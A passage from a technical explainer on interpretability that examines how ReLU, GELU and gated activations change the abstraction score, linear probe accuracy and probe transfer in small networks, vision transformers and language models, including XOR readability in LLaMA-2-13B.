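| Abstraction score | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The ReLU raises all three similarities because it leaves no activation negative. It shrinks the gap between 0.1 and 0.5 from 0.4 to 0.24, but the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 only from 0.4 to 0.30. The score is the ratio of the two gaps.

The slope of g explains the difference. At similarity r, the slope equals the fraction of neurons active for one image that are also active for the other. It is 86% at 0.9, 67% at 0.5 and 53% at 0.1. A red square and a blue circle share fewer active neurons than two red squares do, so more of the neurons that distinguish shapes in red images output zero for blue ones. The table of red and blue images above is an extreme case, in which the two colours share no active neurons.

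With erf, the score in this example depends on the size of the pre-activations. When they are very small, erf is nearly linear and the score stays close to 1. The score falls to 0.90 when their standard deviation is 1, and towards 0.71 as they grow further and erf acts more like a step from −1 to 1. Scaling doesn't affect the score for ReLU, because multiplying every pre-activation by 10 multiplies every activation by 10.

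The drop can be much larger than in the table. If the similarities are 1, 0 and −1, the score before the ReLU is again 1. The ReLU changes the similarities to 1, 0.318 and 0, and the score falls to 0.47.

### What the drop costs a probe

The next table shows the probe errors that correspond to a score of 0.80 at three noise levels. The first column is d/2σ, half the distance between the two shapes' averages in units of the noise. The calculation assumes that the noise is equal in every relevant direction. The last column is for a probe trained on equal numbers of red and blue images. Its weights follow the shared direction S.

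| d/2σ | Trained and tested on one colour | Trained on red, tested on blue | Trained and tested on both colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.85% | 0.22% |

At the middle noise level, the drop in the score raises the error on the new colour from 2.3% to 5.6%, but the error of a probe trained on both colours rises only to 2.9%. A researcher who tests a probe only on the kinds of input it was trained on could easily miss the problem.

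The table keeps d and σ fixed to isolate the effect of the score, although the ReLU changes them too. In the worked example, the ReLU reduces the squared distance between the two averages from 8 to 6.6 times the total variance within a class. The errors after the ReLU could therefore be somewhat higher than in the table, depending on how much of that variance lies along the probe's direction.

A linear probe can read attributes very well even when the score is 0. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with images of digits, which are either odd or even and either small or large. If the four combinations lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the odd–even direction for small digits is perpendicular to the one for large digits, so the score is 0. A linear probe can still read both attributes as well as it could if the combinations formed a square, where the score is 1.

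Transfer therefore has to be tested separately. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses eight experimental conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and reports three measures for each division. The first is ordinary accuracy, where the probe's training and test data come from all eight conditions. The second is transfer, where the probe trains on three conditions from each group and is tested on the remaining two. The third is the abstraction score.

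A weakness of the score is that, unlike ordinary readability, it depends on how the layer's outputs are scaled. Suppose the shape directions are (1, 1) for red and (1, −1) for blue, which gives a score of 0. Halving the second neuron's output changes them to (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a score of 0.6. The best linear probe can undo this change by doubling a weight. A score of exactly 1 or −1 stays the same under any such rescaling, because directions along the same line remain so. Rescaling every neuron to the same spread can therefore change the result of comparing scores before and after an activation function.

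### How the activation function affects the score during training

The theorem compares pre-activations with activations at a single point in training. Yang, Saxe and Latham also calculate the score that the pre-activations approach as training continues. To do this, they assume that the outgoing weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. In their simulations, training under this assumption differed from ordinary gradient descent early on, but much less later.

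The result depends on the ratio ν = |I|²/|S|², where I is the part of the shape direction that reverses with colour and S is the part that doesn't. The inputs and the targets, which are the outputs the network has to learn, each have their own ratio. If the targets are just shape and colour, their ratio is zero, and Yang, Saxe and Latham call them noiseless. The targets' ratio is above zero if, for example, the network also has to output the XOR of shape and colour.

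In a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, the score approaches

α = (1 − √(ν_inputs · ν_targets)) / (1 + √(ν_inputs · ν_targets)).

This is 1 when the targets are noiseless, however strongly the shape direction in the inputs depends on colour. Training removes the dependence because fitting the targets does not require it.

A ReLU network reaches 1 only if the inputs are clean enough. With noiseless targets, and with shape and colour equally strong, the condition for a leaky ReLU with slope a is

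ν_inputs ≤ 1 + 4a/(1 − a)².

The table gives this threshold for several slopes, along with the abstraction score of the inputs at the threshold. The last column gives the final score when ν_inputs is 3, which corresponds to an input score of −0.5.

| Slope | Threshold for ν_inputs | Input score at the threshold | Final score if ν_inputs = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
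| 0.2 | 2.25 | −0.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −0.80 | 1 |
| 1 (linear) | none | none | 1 |

The requirement for ReLU is less strict than it may sound, because the pre-activations can reach a score of 1 even if the red and blue shape directions are perpendicular in the inputs. Beyond that point, the final score falls and approaches −1 as ν_inputs grows. Near −1, a probe trained on red images would give mostly wrong answers on blue ones.

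ReLU's zero gradients may explain why the inputs matter more with ReLU. A neuron that is active only for red images gets no gradient from blue ones, so training doesn't directly push it to respond to shape in the same way for both colours. With a leaky slope, the blue images also contribute to the gradient, and even a slope of 0.1 makes a clear difference in the table. This fits the earlier experiments in which tanh networks followed the targets more closely than ReLU networks.

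When the targets are noisy, following them less closely can help. Yang, Saxe and Latham give an example with a slope of 0.5, ν_inputs = 0.6 and ν_targets = 0.1. The final score is 0.65, while the formula for a linear network gives 0.61. They suggest, but don't test, that this may be why ReLU-like functions do well when a network learns to predict the next word, since the targets are noisy but the inputs have a clear structure.

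Depth and the size of the starting weights also affect the score. In linear networks, extra layers bring the final score closer to that of the targets. With ν_inputs = 0.7 and ν_targets = 0.1, it is 0.58 with one hidden layer and 0.74 with four, and the limit is 0.82. The score can also rise above its final value during training. The smaller the starting weights, the closer it gets to 1 and the longer it stays there, so a network that looks fully abstract may not have finished training. Yang, Saxe and Latham found the same effects in small ReLU networks with skip connections, trained on images of red and blue cubes and spheres.

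All these final scores are for pre-activations, and the activation function lowers them. If a ReLU network reaches a score of 1 in this setting and images of the same class are identical, the similarities are 1, 0 and −1. The ReLU then lowers the score to 0.47, as in the worked example.

This is consistent with the proof by Wang and colleagues that ReLU activations reach a score of 1 at the lowest possible loss, because each neuron in their solution responds to just one label. If a neuron's pre-activation depends on shape but not on colour, clipping can't make its activation depend on colour, so the score stays at 1. Yang, Saxe and Latham instead assume that pre-activations remain normally distributed across neurons, which means most neurons mix the two attributes. A trained network could be closer to either case, which a researcher can check by comparing how strongly each neuron responds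 to the two attributes.

### Replacing GELU in two large models

The theory suggests that removing an activation function should make a trained model's representations more abstract. Yang, Saxe and Latham tested this in two transformers that use GELU. They first ran each model normally and measured the score in the residual stream after a block. Then they replaced the GELU in that block with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and measured the score there again. They didn't retrain the model or alter its other blocks.

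The image model was DINOv3 ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters according to *DINOv3* (2025). *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists 24 blocks for the ViT-L design, each with a hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, so the theory's assumption of a wide layer is reasonable. The test used 4,000 images of red and blue cubes and spheres, with varying object sizes, orientations, and floor and wall colours. In all 24 blocks, replacing GELU raised the score for shape or left it about the same. The score in the unmodified model also rose from layer to layer, as the theory of depth predicts.

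Yang, Saxe and Latham used the language model Gemma 4 E2B, which has 35 blocks, and replaced GELU only in the last block. The attribute was the language of a word, for example English or Spanish, and the contexts were 80 word pairs such as "water" and "agua". For each pair, they subtracted one word's representation from the other's, then averaged the cosine similarity over all 3,160 combinations of two differences. They did this for 18 pairs of languages. They also trained a logistic regression on 40 of the word pairs and tested it on the other 40.

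| Gemma 4 E2B, average of 18 language pairs | With GELU | With the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The score rose for all 18 language pairs. Probe accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17 of them and fell from 85.0% to 83.8% for the French-Spanish pair.

The probes got only about 13 more of the 1,440 test words right, less than one per language pair. Each pair was tested on just 80 words, so the drop for French and Spanish amounts to one word. The 18 results are also not independent, because 15 of the pairs include English and all 18 used the same split. The consistent rise in the score is better evidence than the change in accuracy.

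The probes were accurate even though the score was only about 0.2, because the score compares single word pairs, and much of the difference within a pair has nothing to do with language. A probe averages much of this out. If all the differences had the same length, the average of 40 of them would have a cosine similarity of about 0.43 with a new difference in the unmodified model, and 0.47 after the replacement.

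We would also expect a small effect from this kind of test, because the replacement changed only one of the many blocks that add to the residual stream. Neither test compared a probe on a block's pre-activations with one on its activations, which is the comparison the theorem describes.

In Gemma, the replacement didn't even make the block's hidden layer linear. Facebook Research lists Gemma 4 as using GELU in gated layers. *GRR-CoCa* (2025) gives the formula for such a layer, which without the biases is

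output = (GELU(xW) ⊙ xV) O.

Here x is the layer's input, W, V and O are tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Replacing GELU with the identity leaves the product of xW and xV. A product can make one attribute's direction depend on another. For example, if s and c are each 1 or −1, multiplying (s + c) by (s + c) gives 2 + 2sc, which contains the XOR of the two. The higher scores in Gemma therefore show the effect of removing GELU from the gate while keeping the gate's multiplication.

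The replacement could also have raised the scores for a reason unrelated to the theorem. GELU sets large negative pre-activations to nearly zero, while the identity leaves them unchanged, so the block may add a much larger or differently directed output to the residual stream. Removing the block's output would be a useful control. If that raised the score just as much, the gain would come from weakening the block's contribution rather than from making its hidden layer closer to linear.

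For a developer who trains a monitor on one kind of prompt and uses it on another, comparing probes on pre-activations and activations takes little compute, but the test data must come from a context absent from the probe's training data. If the attribute becomes linearly readable only after the activation function, as XOR did in the textbook example, a linear probe on the pre-activations could not read it even in the training context.

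## Image and language models probed before and after the activation function

In networks not deliberately made to hide information, linear probes usually read an attribute about as well after an activation function as before it, and sometimes better. Alain and Bengio observed this in 2016 in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and two fully connected layers, the second of which outputs the digit. They placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step (which merges neighbouring values) and trained each probe to identify the digit.

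Before training, with random weights, the probes' test error already fell from 8% to 2% through the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at every step except the pre-activations of the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly. Those pre-activations are computed by a linear step, which can lose information that a linear probe could read but can't make any more of it readable.

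The loss rewards linear readability only at the last layer, so Alain and Bengio regard the improvement at earlier layers as a by-product. They probed for the digit, which the network had to output, so the result is weak evidence about attributes that the task doesn't need. The untrained network's result also means that 98% probe accuracy doesn't show that a network has learned anything about digits unless a probe on the same network with random weights does worse.

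### Why random ReLU neurons help a linear probe

XOR shows how a ReLU can help without any training. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1, and let a neuron compute ReLU(a·x₁ + b·x₂) with random weights a and b. Before the ReLU, the inputs with equal signs and the inputs with different signs have the same mean, so a linear probe can't read XOR. After it, the two means differ by

½ · (|a + b| − |a − b|) = ± min(|a|, |b|),

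with a plus if a and b have the same sign. Every neuron that responds to both inputs therefore carries some linear trace of XOR. The textbook solution needs two carefully chosen neurons, but three random ones separate the classes perfectly in 15 cases out of 16. They fail only if all three have their larger weight on the same input, with the same sign. Two inputs with different answers then give zero in every neuron. With ten random neurons, the chance of failure is about 1 in 262,000.

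The same principle applies to digit images, which have far more than four patterns. Each random neuron bends the input space in a different place, and the probe can combine these bends. Zhang and colleagues prove that a wider random layer is more likely to make two classes more linearly separable. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the lower error, because Alain and Bengio measured error on test images and stopped training each probe early.

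### What GELU preserves in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, asked whether two classes that are linearly separable in GPT-2 Small's residual stream remain so in an MLP's hidden layer, after the GELU. Before the GELU, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a weight matrix. These steps are nearly linear, and the matrix maps no direction to zero, so the classes should still be linearly separable in the pre-activations.

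To test the GELU itself, they took the pre-activations x at four random positions in a text and compared the differences between them before and after:

(f(x₁) − f(x₂)) · (f(x₃) − f(x₄)) ≈ λ · (x₁ − x₂) · (x₃ − x₄).

Here f applies the GELU and keeps only the part of the result that the next weights map to zero. Any attribute readable from this part is also readable from the full activations. Across 250,000 samples per layer, the right-hand side explained at least about 80% of the variation in the left-hand side, except in the first layer.

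They also prove that if the relation holds exactly, with a positive λ, separable classes stay separable. The weights of the boundary with the widest margin are a weighted sum of differences between data points. Replacing each point in that sum with its image under f gives new weights. With these weights, the score gap between any "yes" point and any "no" point is λ times the original gap, so it stays positive.

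An approximate relation guarantees much less. In the four-point example, the same comparison before and after the ReLU gives a fit of 99.7%, even though the ReLU makes c unreadable. The fit is high because c accounts for very little of the distance between the points. A fit of 80% therefore can't rule out the loss of any particular attribute.

Makelov and colleagues therefore ran two direct tests. In the first, they used linear regression on the activations after the GELU to predict the residual stream's position along a random direction. The regression explained 71% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. In the second, they encoded a yes/no attribute by adding or subtracting a random direction in the residual stream, then trained a linear probe on 1,600 samples.

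| Size of the planted shift, relative to the residual stream's length | Probe accuracy after GELU |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 10% | 99.6% |

Even very small shifts remain readable. But neither test includes the same probe on the pre-activations, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall the GELU caused. Some of it may come from fitting a probe with 3,072 inputs to so few samples.

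### When the activation function can hide an attribute

The planted attribute was also an easy case. Suppose an attribute is unrelated to everything else in the input and always adds the same vector Δ to the previous layer. It then shifts neuron i's pre-activation by dᵢ = wᵢ·Δ. If a probe gives neuron i the weight dᵢ, adding the attribute to an input changes the probe's score by

Σ dᵢ · [f(zᵢ + dᵢ) − f(zᵢ)],

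where f is now the activation function alone. If f is monotone, no term can be negative, because a neuron that the attribute pushes up can't have a lower activation, and one that it pushes down can't have a higher one. The mean score is therefore higher for inputs with the attribute, and when the class means differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant. The only exception is if no neuron's activation ever changes. With a ReLU, that means every neuron that the attribute shifts stays at or below zero both with and without it, as nearly happened with country in the BlueDot network.

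GELU isn't monotone, but its output falls by at most 0.17 as its input rises, so the negative terms are small. In a layer with thousands of neurons, an attribute normally shifts many pre-activations, and there is no obvious reason why training would suppress all of these shifts.

The argument implies only that a probe can do better than a constant prediction, and variation from other attributes may make a small difference in class means hard to detect. It also assumes that an attribute shifts a neuron by a constant amount. If the shift depends on the rest of the input, a ReLU can bring the class means together or move them apart.

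### Choosing where to probe a transformer

Many researchers probe the residual stream, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini. Others probe a block's hidden layer after the activation function because the model's next step is linear. The block multiplies these activations by a weight matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, so both the block and a linear probe compute weighted sums of the activations.

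Gurnee and colleagues chose this site to look for meaningful individual neurons. They limited each probe to at most k neurons, sometimes only one, and searched for more than 100 attributes in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures right after the nonlinearity, in a LLaMA model, on the grounds that the nonlinearity is the main thing the block adds to what attention already supplied.

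A probe placed after the activation function misses information that bypasses the block through the skip connection, as well as information that was linearly readable only in strongly negative pre-activations. Tests that replaced GELU with the identity suggested that the probe may also transfer less well to new contexts.

Another problem is that the probe may read information that later layers never receive. Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", and the next weights add them together. The difference between the neurons identifies the attribute perfectly, but their sum is always 1, so nothing about the attribute reaches the residual stream. In GPT-2 the hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, so the next weights discard at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions.

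Makelov and colleagues show that this can also make an intervention misleading. They combined two directions. The first tracks the attribute, but the next weights ignore it. The second affects the output but normally doesn't vary with the attribute. Editing the activations along the combined direction changes the model's answer, even if the layer normally plays no part in producing that answer. They found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the next weights ignore, so removing that part is a useful check on any direction found after the activation function.

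### Image models on both sides of GELU

*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) compared probing sites in a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. The table gives the probe accuracy in percent at the best layer for each site, on seven of the paper's eleven datasets.

| Dataset | Before GELU | After GELU | Block's output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
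| CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 66.8 | 71.2 | 60.9 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 59.9 | 63.4 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| Sketches | 31.1 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| Flowers | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.6 |
| Pets | 88.5 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 89.2 |

Accuracy was higher after the GELU on eight of the eleven datasets, by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points, and lower on CIFAR-10, flowers and pets, by 4.8 to 7.0 points. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that the wide hidden layer helps disentangle attributes and that the GELU filters out noise, but they didn't test this.

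The three drops probably occurred because the fitting procedure missed better probes, not because the GELU destroyed linear copies. The block's output is a weighted sum of the activations after the GELU, so any linear probe on the output is equivalent to a linear probe on those activations. The probes on the output did better on exactly these three datasets, so better probes on the activations must exist.

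The gains are consistent, but they too need some caution because they are not much larger than the differences that fitting the probe can produce by itself. The step from the block's normalised input to the pre-activations is linear and quadruples the number of dimensions, so it should hardly change what a linear probe can read. Accuracy still fell by 2.6 points at that step on one clip-art dataset. Five of the eight gains also come from corrupted versions of the same CIFAR-10 images.

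*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, a much larger study from November 2026, reports more than 144,000 probe evaluations at eight sites per block. In 15 image models with up to 7 billion parameters, tested on 18 datasets, the site after the activation function gave the best result in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The site that was best next most often, the normalised input to the hidden layer, led in 9.3%.

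In this study, the earlier problem with the three datasets largely disappeared. In the 307-million-parameter version of the same kind of vision transformer, probes after the last GELU beat probes on the final residual stream by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on flowers and 4.5 on pets. The study used larger models, averaged over image patches and rescaled each probe input to the same spread, so any of these changes could be responsible.

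The advantage of this site tended to be larger on images unlike those in the model's training data. This is compatible with the finding that activation functions make probes transfer less well, because most of these tests trained and tested the probe on the same kind of image. They measured how well a probe could read data unfamiliar to the model, rather than how well a trained probe transferred to a new context.

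### Gated activations in current language models

Most current language models have replaced the plain activation function with a gated one. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. It works like Gemma's gated layers, but with Swish in place of GELU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the formula for one neuron:

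activation = Swish(gate) · input,

where the gate and the input are the neuron's two pre-activations and Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z). Suppose attribute A sets the gate to 2 or −2, and attribute B sets the input to 1 or −1.

| A | B | Gate | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 1.76 |
| yes | no | 2 | −1 | −1.76 |
| no | yes | −2 | 1 | −0.24 |
| no | no | −2 | −1 | 0.24 |

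The activation is negative if and only if exactly one of A and B is true, so a linear probe can read their XOR from this single neuron. It can't read A, because the mean activation is zero whether A is true or false. A can be recovered only nonlinearly, from the size of the activation. If the input had a mean above zero, A would be partly linearly readable, and in a real layer other neurons can also carry it.

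Few studies have tested probes both before and after a gate in current language models. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* is the broadest, covering nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. In all but one model, the best place to probe was the normalised input to the gated hidden layer. At 60% of the model's depth, probes there beat probes on the final residual stream by 2.0 to 3.5 points. In image models, by contrast, the best place to probe was usually just after the activation function.

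This doesn't prove that gating destroys linear copies. Probes after the gate have more inputs to fit (12,288 in Qwen3 8B, compared with 4,096 before the layer), and the classification tasks differ from those for images. The AIMv2 image models also use SwiGLU, and in the 307-million-parameter version, probes after the last gate beat probes on the final residual stream by 0.7 points on average. Gating alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference.

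### XORs of unrelated attributes

In 2024, an interpretability researcher tried to disprove a colleague's suggestion that language models often make the XOR of two attributes linearly readable, even when they have no obvious use for it. The test used about 1,500 statements that a city is in a certain country, along with their negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and each negation began with the same name as its original. The researcher trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream at layer 14, using the activations at the full stop ending each statement.

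The probes read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation", meaning whether exactly one of the two was true, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. They did the same for every other pair of attributes tested, including whether a text contained the word "true" and whether it contained "banana". Removing the difference in means between negated and plain statements stopped linear probes from reading negation, but they could still read its XORs with other attributes.

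Some attempts to reproduce this were less successful. In another model, probes read both attributes with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. For XOR, 75% is a better baseline than 50%, because a probe can reach 75% even if the model doesn't represent XOR linearly. It can do so by reading whether at least one attribute is true, which gives the right answer in three of the four cases.

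Several explanations are possible:

- **Random mixing.** Any nonlinear layer may produce XORs by accident, as random ReLU neurons do. The researcher shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, repeated the test and concluded that randomness alone was not enough. Someone else then found readable XORs in small random ReLU networks with skip connections, provided that the input contained some redundancy.
- **Other useful attributes.** With attributes coded as 0 or 1, XOR equals A + B − 2·(A and B). A model that stores "first name Michael", "last name Jordan" and "Michael Jordan" along three separate directions therefore makes the XOR of the first two readable too. The researcher thought an explanation of this kind most likely, with many weakly related attributes each contributing a little, but found it surprising that the signals would add up to nearly perfect accuracy.
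- **Use by the model.** Some XORs are useful. A negated statement is true exactly when the plain one is false, so its truth depends on an XOR. This doesn't explain "true" and "banana", unless the model computes many combinations in advance because some of them may be useful later.

Probes for truth transferred well from Alice statements to Bob statements, though less well from plain to negated statements. The transfer from Alice to Bob puzzled the researcher, because if the XOR were as strong as the attributes, the abstraction score would be zero, and a probe trained only on Alice statements would do no better than chance on Bob statements.

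Several people replied that XORs are probably present but weak, and the data supported this. The attribute "contains a negation" lay along the direction of greatest variation and "begins with Alice" along the third greatest, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward.

A ReLU layer would produce weak XORs like these. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation varies with a standard deviation of 1 because of other attributes, and A and B each shift it up or down by 0.1. After the ReLU, the mean activation differs by 0.1 between the two values of A, but by only 0.008 between the two values of the XOR. A probe can add up these small differences over thousands of neurons and read the XOR accurately. But an XOR part 8% as long as the shared part lowers the abstraction score only from 1 to about 0.99, so it would hardly affect transfer.

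This calculation shows that accidental mixing can in principle make the XOR readable, but not that it does so in LLaMA-2-13B. That model uses SwiGLU, which multiplies attributes directly, and its attention and normalisation steps are also nonlinear. Probes on the residual stream can't distinguish these sources. Probing on both sides of each gate, and before and after each attention step, would show where the XOR first becomes readable.
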